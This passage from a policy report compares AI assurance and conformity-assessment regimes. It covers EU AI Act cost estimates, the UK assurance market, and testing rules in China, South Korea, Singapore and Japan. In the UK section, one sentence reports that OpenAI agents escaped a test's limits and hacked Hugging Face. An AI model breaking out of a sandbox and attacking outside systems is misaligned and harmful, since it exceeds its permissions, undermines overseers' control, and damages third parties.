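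Outside assessment costs extra. The study put a full examination of one AI unit at €23,000, with €4,800 for the company's own paperwork and €18,200 for roughly 50 hours of a notified body's time. If the product already needed an examination for other reasons, adding the AI would cost €16,800. The Commission estimated €3,000 to €7,500 for a narrower service, in which a notified body spends one to two and a half days reviewing a system's documentation. An audit of the company's quality management system would add €1,000 to €2,000 a day.

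### From one system to the whole EU

To reach a total for the EU, the researchers divided forecast spending on AI by €170,000. Their higher forecast for 2025 was €66.3 billion, or about 390,000 AI units. They assumed that 10 per cent of these would be high-risk, but acknowledged that the true share is unknown. At €18,629 each, those 39,000 units would cost €726 million. A lower forecast of AI spending gave €347 million. The European Commission used a range of 5 to 15 per cent and estimated compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million in 2025.

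The estimates for assessment differ more. The study's figure of €727 million in 2025 is based on an outside examination of every high-risk system. At the study's prices, about €600 million of this would have been notified bodies' fees. The Commission expected only some high-risk systems to need a third party and put the cost of verification at around €100 million. Most of the certification market in the study's projection depended on a requirement that every high-risk system be examined by an outside body, which the EU did not adopt.

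In July 2021, Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, put the cost much higher, at €31 billion over five years, and the figure made headlines. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17 per cent by all AI investment, although the main requirements cover only high-risk systems and many companies already meet some of them.

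The study's own tables support CEPS. Adding up its yearly compliance costs for 2021 to 2025 under different assumptions gives these totals:

| Assumptions | Five-year total |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, higher spending forecast, no deduction for existing practice | €31.3 billion |
| 10 per cent of systems, higher forecast, no deduction | €3.1 billion |
| 10 per cent of systems, higher forecast, existing practice deducted | €2.4 billion |
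| 10 per cent of systems, lower forecast, existing practice deducted | €1.0 billion |

The top row, which matches Mueller's figure, is for a law covering every AI system, an option the Commission had rejected. Even the €2.4 billion did not materialise on this timetable, because the high-risk duties had not begun by the end of 2025.

In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller reasonably argued that the debate depended on the share of systems that are high-risk. His report classed about 35 per cent of the economy as high-risk by counting whole sectors, such as education and health. CEPS objected that the Act covers only specific uses within those sectors, so software for assessing students is high-risk but most other school software is not. Yet even if 35 per cent of AI systems were high-risk, the study's method would give about €8.5 billion after deducting existing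 practice, roughly a quarter of Mueller's total.

### The bill for a small provider

The two sides also disagreed about the cost to small companies. Mueller wrote that a small or medium-sized business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS answered that its study instead estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a new quality management system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. It suggested that Mueller had added the maintenance figure to the upper setup figure. But the study also adds setup and maintenance together, giving a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no existing system. Mueller therefore reported the study's upper limit fairly, though that limit is a poor guide to what a typical company would pay.

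The Commission left the cost of setting up a quality management system out of its totals. According to ITIF, its staff said including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but less so for a small software company, and the study itself predicted that smaller companies would be less likely to have one. Article 17 requires Tamar to have a quality management system even though no notified body will check it.

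The study's figures for these systems came mainly from Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a 100-person company launching one medical device. Of 11 people who answered a workshop survey, six thought his estimates the most realistic. For smaller companies, the researchers treated about half of most costs as fixed and scaled the rest by the number of employees:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × employees ÷ 100

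If Tamar has 50 employees and one product, the formula gives these first-year costs, in thousands of euros and rounded:

| Cost | No existing quality system | Existing quality system |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the quality system and train staff | 61–121 | 5 |
| Set up an information security system | 23 | 23 |
| Write documentation | 10–25 | 10–25 |
| Employ someone to maintain the quality system | 62 | 62 |
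| Tamar's own costs | 156–231 | 99–114 |
| Outside audits and reviews | 60–88 | 60–88 |
| Study's total | 216–319 | 159–202 |

Tamar doesn't have to pay for the outside audits and reviews, because hiring software goes through internal control. Its first-year bill is therefore €156,000 to €231,000 if it has no quality system, and €99,000 to €114,000 if it has one. The second range is probably still too high because, according to the study, a company with an existing system would already be paying someone to maintain it. Without that salary, the bill falls to between €37,000 and €52,000. Work on the software itself, such as checking the training data, would add between €6,000 (the Commission's estimate) and €21,500 (the study's estimate, which excludes human oversight).

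Tamar might spend less than this on a new quality system, because the Act lets smaller companies adopt a proportionate one and the 2026 amendment extends a simplified version to all small and medium-sized providers. It might spend more, because the study leaves out most legal and consulting fees. If Tamar sold emotion-recognition software instead, and no harmonised standard or common specification existed, it would need a notified body and would also pay most of the €60,000 to €88,000 for outside audits.

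## The United Kingdom promotes an assurance industry without requiring audits, 2021–2026

Tamar will eventually have to complete the EU's conformity assessment to sell its ranking software to a supermarket in Dublin, but British law requires nothing similar for a sale to a supermarket in Leeds. British equality and data protection laws apply to the software, but neither obliges anyone to hire an outside auditor. While the EU was writing its AI Act, British governments tried to increase the supply of assurance and hoped that companies would choose to buy it.

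The policy dates from December 2021, when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, published a roadmap for AI assurance. The centre wanted a working market within about five years, with better standards, a recognised profession and more demand from buyers, but it did not propose a general duty to audit. It later became a unit of DSIT and commissioned the research behind *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, published in November 2024.

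### Why companies were not buying

DSIT blamed weak demand for AI assurance mainly on a lack of knowledge. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44 per cent felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Almost all the leaders surveyed knew what a risk assessment was, but only 61 per cent were familiar with conformity assessments and 35 per cent with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

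DSIT found that outside assessors struggled to access AI models. Developers already have access to their own models, which may explain why they are the largest group of suppliers of assurance. But members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

DSIT's remedies, none of which requires companies to buy assurance, were a website that collects guidance and tools, a guide to terminology, research funding, and a second roadmap, this one for third-party assurance.

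Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did the economic analysis, gave a broader diagnosis in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, which lists four market barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. Better guidance helps with the first, because a supermarket that understands bias audits can ask Tamar for one. It does much less about externalities, which here are benefits to people who don't pay for the audit. If an audit stops the software from marking down parents, the parents gain most, but Tamar pays for the audit. Tamar could understand this and still decide not to buy one. The usual remedies for an externality are a subsidy or a legal duty, and Frontier did recommend incentives for companies to take up assurance.

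Some British demand for assurance comes from foreign legislation. DSIT cites research by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, which suggests that buyers of assurance increasingly look to the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law. A London audit firm may therefore earn some of its income because of EU law, even though the British government counts that income towards the success of its domestic industry.

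### Certifying the auditors

By 2025 the government was also worried about quality. Its roadmap that September noted that certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, but none came from a body accredited by UKAS. Buyers therefore had little way to tell good assessors from bad ones. The roadmap also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

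The roadmap considered three models for fixing this: professionalisation, process certification and accreditation. The table has four rows because professionalisation can be done through certification or registration.

| Model | Who or what earns the mark | Main obstacle in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification | A person who develops expertise through recognised training | No agreement on which skills the job needs |
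| Professional registration | A person whose existing skills meet a professional standard | No such standard, and no authority to apply it |
| Process certification | A method, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits | Technical standards were new and few firms used them |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Too few standards to accredit firms against |

Suppose Tamar hires an audit firm. Under professionalisation, the person who runs the audit would hold a qualification, much as an accountant does. Process certification would put a quality mark on the firm's method for measuring bias, and accreditation would have UKAS examine the firm itself. None of these would certify Tamar's software, because the government left AI product certification out of the exercise.

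The government put professionalisation first because it judged that the market was not mature enough for the other two, which both depend on technical standards still in development. Certifying a process too early could also suggest that experts agreed on a method when they did not, and make it harder for firms to improve the method later. The government was also concerned about cost. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have stayed out because of the expense. Assurance firms also tailor their work to each client, so a single audit might combine several processes that each needed a certificate.

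Accreditation had begun on a small scale, with UKAS running a pilot to accredit bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. But firms in the wider market do such different work that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them.

A code of ethics can require auditors to disclose conflicts of interest before anyone has settled how to measure bias in a hiring tool. Under the roadmap, a new consortium would therefore spend its first year writing a voluntary code, helping to develop a skills framework and mapping the information assessors need from their clients. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors because their specialism is relatively mature. The government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately.

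This order makes sense, and it fits the government's earlier finding that certification tends to mature late in other industries. But a qualified auditor still needs a method and access to the system. Clients may refuse access to protect trade secrets, or because they don't know which documents an auditor needs. The roadmap promised to explore ways to get firms to follow good practice on sharing information, but only "in the future". A professional title also won't bring auditors new customers unless companies already want audits.

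*Going pro* (2025), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, described existing assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The institute was still hopeful about voluntary demand. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* quotes its argument that companies may adopt assurance to protect their reputations, win customers' trust and reassure investors, and that a recognised profession would strengthen these incentives. This is plausible where customers can recognise good assurance and care about it, but job applicants have no such influence because they do not choose the software that ranks them.

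The consortium launched in June 2026, with techUK leading its industry advisory group. In its announcement, techUK wrote that the sector still had no agreed competency framework, clear career pathways or professional body. The first roadmap had called for a profession four and a half years earlier. According to techUK's *One year on*, the National Physical Laboratory now leads a Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to help deliver the aims of the government's £11 million innovation fund and bring technical assurance tools to market faster.

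### Counting 524 firms

The government's evidence that the industry is already large comes from Frontier's study. It counted firms that supply AI assurance commercially in the UK and excluded charities, universities and research organisations.

| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
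| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |
| Total | 524 | 100% |

These firms mainly sell advice, training and help with procedures, as well as technical tools for assessing AI systems. They sold little certification because, according to DSIT, the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in 2024.

Frontier put the combined GVA of the 524 firms at £1.01 billion. The specialised companies contributed £0.36 billion, or 36 per cent. The other £0.65 billion came from 440 firms, most of which presumably sell other things too, so the total depends heavily on how much of their work counts as assurance. A hypothetical developer might have 500 engineers and a GVA of £100 million. If 25 of the engineers build and run tests, splitting GVA by headcount attributes £5 million to assurance. Also counting another 50 who fix the faults that the tests reveal would triple the figure to £15 million.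 Either count is reasonable, but the choice between them, applied to 225 developers, could change the national total by hundreds of millions of pounds.

DSIT estimates that 12,572 people work in the market, 96 per cent of them at specialised companies and AI developers. That leaves about 500 people across 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, an average of between two and three each. The list of suppliers therefore includes many firms that do very little assurance.

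The specialised companies also vary widely in size. Their average GVA is about £4.3 million, yet DSIT describes most of them as micro, small or medium-sized. GVA per worker across the whole market is about £80,000, so a microbusiness with nine employees would produce roughly £720,000. A few much larger companies probably produce much of the £0.36 billion. Even this narrower figure includes consultancy, training and software, so it does not measure independent auditing.

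DSIT compares its 84 specialised companies with the 17 that an earlier government study found and concludes that the market grew significantly in two years, but part of the increase may come from a more thorough search or a wider definition. The 2025 roadmap counts 161 "UK-based" assurance firms and repeats the figure of 524 suppliers. If both figures come from the same count, more than two-thirds of the suppliers are based abroad.

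### Two projections for 2035

The 2024 paper projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion of GVA by 2035. Ten months later, the roadmap put the potential at more than £18.8 billion. Both start from £1.01 billion in 2024, so the growth that each implies over eleven years is easy to compute:

annual growth = (GVA in 2035 ÷ GVA in 2024)^(1/11) − 1

| | 2024 paper | 2025 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
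| GVA in 2035 | £6.53 billion | £18.8 billion |
| Multiple of 2024 | 6.5 | 18.6 |
| Implied annual growth | 18.5% | 30.5% |
| GVA in 2030 at that rate | £2.8 billion | £5.0 billion |
| Workers needed in 2035 at 2024 GVA per worker | 81,000 | 234,000 |

Imperial College London dates Frontier's study to May 2024, so some of its data may be from 2023. If the starting figure is for 2023, the growth would be spread over twelve years and the rates would be a little lower, at about 17 and 28 per cent a year.

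The lower projection assumes that the trend of the previous five years would continue even if many of the barriers remained. Ministers presented the result more favourably. According to the foreword to DSIT's paper, the market could move beyond £6.53 billion "if action is taken", and the UK government said in a press release that it was "poised to grow six-fold". But on Frontier's assumption, most of that growth would happen without new policy, so ministers could take credit only for growth above the projection. The assumption is also optimistic, because young markets often grow quickly from a small base and then slow down.

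The higher projection depends instead on the country addressing "barriers to widespread AI adoption". The roadmap gives no calculation for it. The reasoning probably follows DSIT's earlier point that assurance is a derivative product, meaning that demand for it rises as companies use more AI. On that view, the extra £12.3 billion is mostly a forecast about AI adoption. Neither document's projection depends on a law requiring audits.

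In 2024 the assurance market equalled about 8.6 per cent of the British AI sector's £11.8 billion of GVA, although the two studies may define their sectors differently. For assurance to reach £18.8 billion in 2035 at the same percentage, the AI sector would have to grow to about £220 billion, or to about £76 billion for the £6.53 billion projection. If the sector grew less than this, companies would have to spend a larger share of their AI budgets on assurance, and a legal duty is one thing that could make them do so.

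Growth of 30 per cent a year is possible in a technology spreading this fast, but sustaining it for eleven years would be much harder than achieving it once. The UK government's sector study estimates that British AI revenue rose by about 68 per cent in 2024. However, diversified companies accounted for 96 per cent of the increase, while revenue at dedicated AI companies rose by only 9 per cent. The workforce figures in the table also make sustained growth look difficult, since 234,000 people is more than two and a half times the 86,139 who worked in the entire AI sector in 2024. Automated testing could reduce the number of people needed, but it might also lower prices and therefore revenue.

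Frontier also estimated unmet demand, the gap between the market's turnover and what buyers might spend, at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The top of this range is nearly five times the bottom, so the estimate is mainly evidence of how little was known about potential demand. It can't be added to the GVA figures, because it compares turnover with spending. The £6.53 billion figure is best read as a continuation of the existing trend, and the £18.8 billion figure as an ambition.

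### The case for compulsory checks

The government planned one set of binding rules, announced in 2024, for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI, but Parliament had passed no such law by November 2026. A 2024 briefing published by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, went further and recommended a three-year roadmap to mandatory assurance standards, along with £50 million for prizes and other payments for specific technical achievements.

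In the meantime, Britain relied on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests advanced models. Developers give it access voluntarily. This arrangement came under pressure in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September the minister wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

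Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the case for compulsion in November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or learn about incidents, and it doesn't settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree. If AISI found that a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack, while the developer's own tests suggested it couldn't, AISI could try to persuade the developer to wait but would have no power to delay the release.

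The committee identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. Two bear directly on assurance, namely the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models and the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. With access, AISI could run its own tests on a model. Verification would also provide an independent check on developers' claims about matters such as security and monitoring, which testers may be unable to see from the model alone. The committee also wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

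Byrne raised a related problem with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November, in an exchange he published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He said that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about its safety work. When evaluation is voluntary, the company has a large say in what the public learns from it, though it may have good security reasons for a redaction. A statute could let someone else decide what is redacted.

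There are serious arguments for caution. The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain, much as the EU does with conformity assessment, but a developer might respond by releasing its models there later or not at all. A threat to do so would be more credible against Britain alone than against a large group of countries. Legislators would also have to decide what verifiers should check. *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026), notes that people still disagree about what the risks are and how best to reduce them.

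Burnham proposed four principles, covering human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good, and suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a plan to seek international agreement on the principles, in a "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. A G20 agreement would reduce the risk that developers avoid a country with strict rules, but it could take years and might produce only another set of principles. Until Parliament legislates, the principle of independent verification creates no statutory demand for assurance in Britain.

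Even a law that gave the committee what it wants might do little for most of the 524 suppliers, because so few companies develop the most advanced models. To illustrate with invented numbers, five developers each buying four verifications a year at £5 million apiece would spend £100 million in total, less than 1 per cent of the £12.3 billion difference between the two projections. If AISI did the work instead, or the government employed the experts inside the companies, private auditors might earn nothing from it.

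A duty covering ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, would apply to far more organisations. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is closer to this approach. The committee describes the existing law as "patchy and confused" and complains that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For a hiring tool, that would often be Tamar rather than the supermarket, so an audit requirement based on this principle would probably produce fewer audit sales than one aimed at employers.

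## Testing and certification rules in China, South Korea, Singapore and Japan, 2022–2026

China requires companies to let the authorities test a chatbot before they offer it to the public, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees. South Korea has passed a general AI law but suspended most of its penalties. Singapore and Japan rely on voluntary testing.

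### Filing before launch in China

The Chinese procedure grew out of a simple registration rule. From March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, required companies with influential recommendation algorithms to file their details within ten working days of starting the service. In July 2023 it issued interim measures that extended this filing duty (*beian*) to generative AI. The measures mostly refer back to the earlier rules, so they read as if a company could launch first and file afterwards.

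Scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' view that many companies only had to register their own security assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers and describes two filing systems. The original algorithm filing is largely a formality. Generative AI services open to the public then face a second filing, in which the authorities test the model directly, often several times. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) likewise describes the Chinese system as pre-market approval.

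Suppose a company called Tamar develops a model for a careers chatbot for Chinese job seekers. It would submit a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and open test accounts for officials. If officials disliked the model's answers, Tamar would adjust the model and try again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, but it can spend a long time repeating this process. Software that Tamar sells only to employers would probably avoid the second filing, although industry insiders described cases in which officials had applied the requirement to such products.

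Tamar could also build the chatbot on a model that another company has already filed. It would then only have to register with the local CAC office, which is simpler.

### Question banks and pass marks

The technical standard for the filing is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) classes it as a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for filing large models. It sets numerical pass marks, unlike New York's audit law or the EU's AI Act.

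*Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, plus 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. An assessor then draws samples.

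| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
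| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

Tamar's chatbot could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. It would also have to refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every politically sensitive question.

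Tamar writes these questions itself, which is a weakness. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. Tamar could choose the remaining 870 because its model handles them well. Officials also run tests, which provides a check on this, but Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. CSET, in its introduction to the translation, also questions whether the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry.

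The standard also creates continuing work. Tamar would update its question banks at least monthly and its library of 10,000 or more keywords at least weekly. It would also repeat the safety assessment after each important model update, but the standard calls for doing this in-house. Some of this work is political censorship, which a forecaster would have to separate from the bias or security testing that Western assurance firms sell.

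### Who tests the models

The developer tests before the authorities do, and may hire a third party to help. GB/T 45654-2025 is also intended as a reference for third-party evaluators, and an earlier draft, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, let developers choose between assessing themselves and hiring a third party.

Some of Bit Wise's lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced its own tests to outside agencies, which they could not identify. If so, regulation directly creates work for these agencies, but the regulator picks them and a private auditor cannot compete for Tamar's business. The lawyers were interviewed between April and June 2024 and described procedures that kept changing, so the arrangement may be different now.

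Local governments sometimes subsidize the cost of filing. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues, who conclude that filing also serves as industrial policy. The maximum subsidy could exceed what a small company spends on the easier filing.

### Compulsory labels

Since 1 September 2025, China has also required companies to label AI-generated content. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a translation in a database of AI laws, describes labels that people can see or hear, such as a notice at the start of a video, and labels in the file's metadata that identify the company that generated the content. A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the labelling methods, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates it in full.

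Online platforms must check for the hidden label. If a video platform finds one, it tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader declares that the video is AI-generated, the platform warns viewers that it might be. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI content. App stores must check an AI app's labelling materials before listing it, and developers must supply such materials when they file.

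These rules create demand for labelling and detection software, but platforms do not need an outside certificate. A large platform can write its own software, while a small one may prefer to buy it.

### What the Chinese counts measure

The official list of filed services has grown quickly. The latest total comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of filings in September and October. The August 2024 figure comes from Bit Wise, and the others come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2024 year-end totals were calculated by subtraction from the MLex figures.

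| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

National filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Local registrations, which cover apps that rely on another company's filed model, nearly doubled from about 28 a month to 52. These apps are therefore growing faster than filed services, which limits demand for full assessments.

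Pi and colleagues report a much larger total of 5,822 registered algorithms in November 2025, but most of these appear to come from the easier algorithm filing. The total would therefore greatly overstate how many models officials had tested.

The counts also leave out unsuccessful and unfinished filings, and they don't include prices. If developers had paid an invented price of 200,000 yuan for an outside assessment of each of the 497 services filed between January and October 2026, assessors would have earned about 99 million yuan. The true figure could be far lower because developers can do their own assessments.

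Companies have a strong reason to file. Pi and colleagues note that an unfiled service can face removal or fines, and some app stores now ask for a registration number. The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns, and Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of one dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. Officials removed over six million pieces of illegal content in the same phase, so missing filings were probably only part of what they were looking for. Even so, enforcement is far more active than in New York.

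### South Korea's duties without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI. It also sets safety requirements for frontier models, according to Andrew Eichen's article for the privacy association IAPP. "High-impact" is similar to the EU's "high-risk" and covers uses such as health care, lending and hiring.

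According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from the Stimson Center, Articles 33 to 35 of the Act set the rules for high-impact systems. Tamar would first decide whether its hiring software qualifies, and could ask the government to confirm this. It would then need a plan for managing risks, a way of explaining results, measures to protect users, human oversight and records of all this. Under the Act, it should also try to assess the software's effect on people's fundamental rights. Tamar can do all of this work itself.

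The Act encourages certification. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes ethics principles intended to support "self-verification and certification" by AI organisations. Companies should try to get certified before they offer high-impact AI, and public bodies should give priority to certified products. That priority could matter more to Tamar than the request to try, because a rival with a certificate might win a ministry contract.

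The penalties are light compared with those in the EU, where the maximum fine for a large company is at least €15 million. Chambers, a legal publisher, lists three grounds for a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000): failing to give the required notice about AI, failing to appoint a local representative if the company is a large foreign business, and disobeying a corrective order. If Tamar had no risk management plan, the government would therefore have to order it to write one before imposing a fine.

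The Ministry of Science and ICT will generally defer both these fines and investigations during a grace period of at least one year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. Deferring investigations probably weakens demand more than deferring fines, since officials who do not investigate will seldom discover that a plan is missing.

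The duties themselves have not been postponed, so the Act does create statutory demand for internal compliance work. But Tamar could put off much of that spending until 2027 at little risk. An article published by the IAPP argues that the delay and the Act's narrow reach neutralise it, and quotes ministry documents describing an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". This slightly overstates the case, because cautious companies may prepare early and customers may ask for evidence. The ministry has published guidelines and opened a help desk to make preparation cheaper, which also gives small companies less reason to hire consultants.

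### Singapore pairs companies with testers

Singapore has put more effort into making testing available. AI Verify, the toolkit it launched in 2022, lets a company test its own AI system and produce a report for customers. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), now runs the programme.

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, they matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The testers examined complete applications because most existing work concentrated on the underlying models. A model that performs well alone can still fail once a hospital connects it to patient records, and a hospital can tolerate fewer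 errors than a shop's customer service desk.

The main lesson about method was that testing still needs human experts. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), the pilot's organisers found them essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Someone testing a medical chatbot, for example, has to work out which mistakes would matter to a doctor. This work is harder to automate than calculating New York's impact ratio and will probably remain more expensive.

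There is less evidence on cost. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports more than 100 participants and "hundreds of hours". Across 17 applications, this suggests tens of hours each, but the figure is too vague to estimate a price from. The organisers also arranged the pairings, so the pilot did not show how many companies would look for a tester on their own or pay the full commercial rate.

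The pilot led to a voluntary starter kit for testing. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the kit initially covered: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attack. The pilot's permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. The Edge Singapore reported in 2026 that the sandbox had tested 30 applications.

In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit AI testing firms, due to open in the third quarter of the year. The AI Verify Foundation will check that each firm can perform the tests it advertises, has a sound record and is financially stable. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It applies to the testing firm and does not certify that any AI system is safe. Seven firms, including Advai, Resaro, PwC and Ernst & Young, have expressed early interest,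 according to The Edge Singapore.

The British government considered accrediting assurance firms in 2025 and decided that their work was too varied. Singapore's accreditation scheme reduces this problem because it covers only technical testing of generative AI and records the scope in which each firm is competent. Enterprise Singapore reports that the country has also proposed a standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make testing comparable internationally. The accreditation scheme may help a hospital choose a tester, and it introduces testers to possible clients, but it does not require the hospital to hire a tester.

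### Japan chooses guidance

Japan's parliament passed the country's first AI law on 28 May 2025. According to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, the act promotes AI research and use, sets basic principles and contains no monetary penalties. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) explains this approach by saying that guidance encourages companies to act voluntarily, while excessive regulation could hinder innovation.

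According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), Japan's government added to this framework in December 2025 with guidelines that promote voluntary, risk-based governance, and the cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan four days later. A July 2026 version of the plan (Cabinet Office, 2026) has a section on "Leading AI Governance".

The Japan AI Safety Institute has published guides to AI safety evaluation and red teaming, which companies can use if they want to test. Tamar could have its own engineers follow them or give them to an outside tester as a specification. The guides make a test easier to buy, but whether Tamar tests still depends on its customers. Keeping testing voluntary avoids fixing a poor test method in law, but leaves job applicants with little protection if employers do not ask for testing.

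### Who has to buy what

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| China: tests and filing before launch | In force | The developer, followed by the authorities or agencies they choose |
| China: content labels | In force | The company, with its own or purchased software |
| South Korea: duties for high-impact AI | In force, with most fines and investigations deferred | The company |
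| South Korea: certification | Encouraged | A certifier, if the company wants one |
| Singapore: application testing | Voluntary | The company or an outside tester |
| Japan: evaluation and red teaming | Voluntary | The company or an outside tester |

None of these measures requires a company to choose and pay an independent assessor. China's rules probably cause the most spending, but most of it goes on staff, software and data. Private auditors might have better prospects in South Korea if public buyers begin to favour certified products.

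None of the four governments appears to have published an estimate of its AI assurance market comparable to the British figure of £1.01 billion. China publishes the number of approved services, and Singapore publishes the number of applications tested through its programmes. Estimating market size from either figure would require data on how many companies hired outside firms and what they paid.

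## The EU postpones its high-risk rules, 2025–2026

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, whereas South Korea put its duties for high-impact AI into force and deferred most of the penalties. Tamar was supposed to finish the conformity assessment of its hiring software by 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that deadline and extended it to 2 December 2027. Most of the technical standards did not yet exist, and member states were late in appointing the authorities and assessors that the AI Act relies on.

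### How a standard gets legal force

The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write harmonised standards. In this case it asked CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join the committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings to check that drafts fit the law but do not take part in the drafting, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards.

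JTC 21 sends each finished draft to "enquiry", a consultation in which national members comment and vote. The members normally hold a second, formal vote before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Following the standard gives Tamar a presumption of conformity only after that citation.

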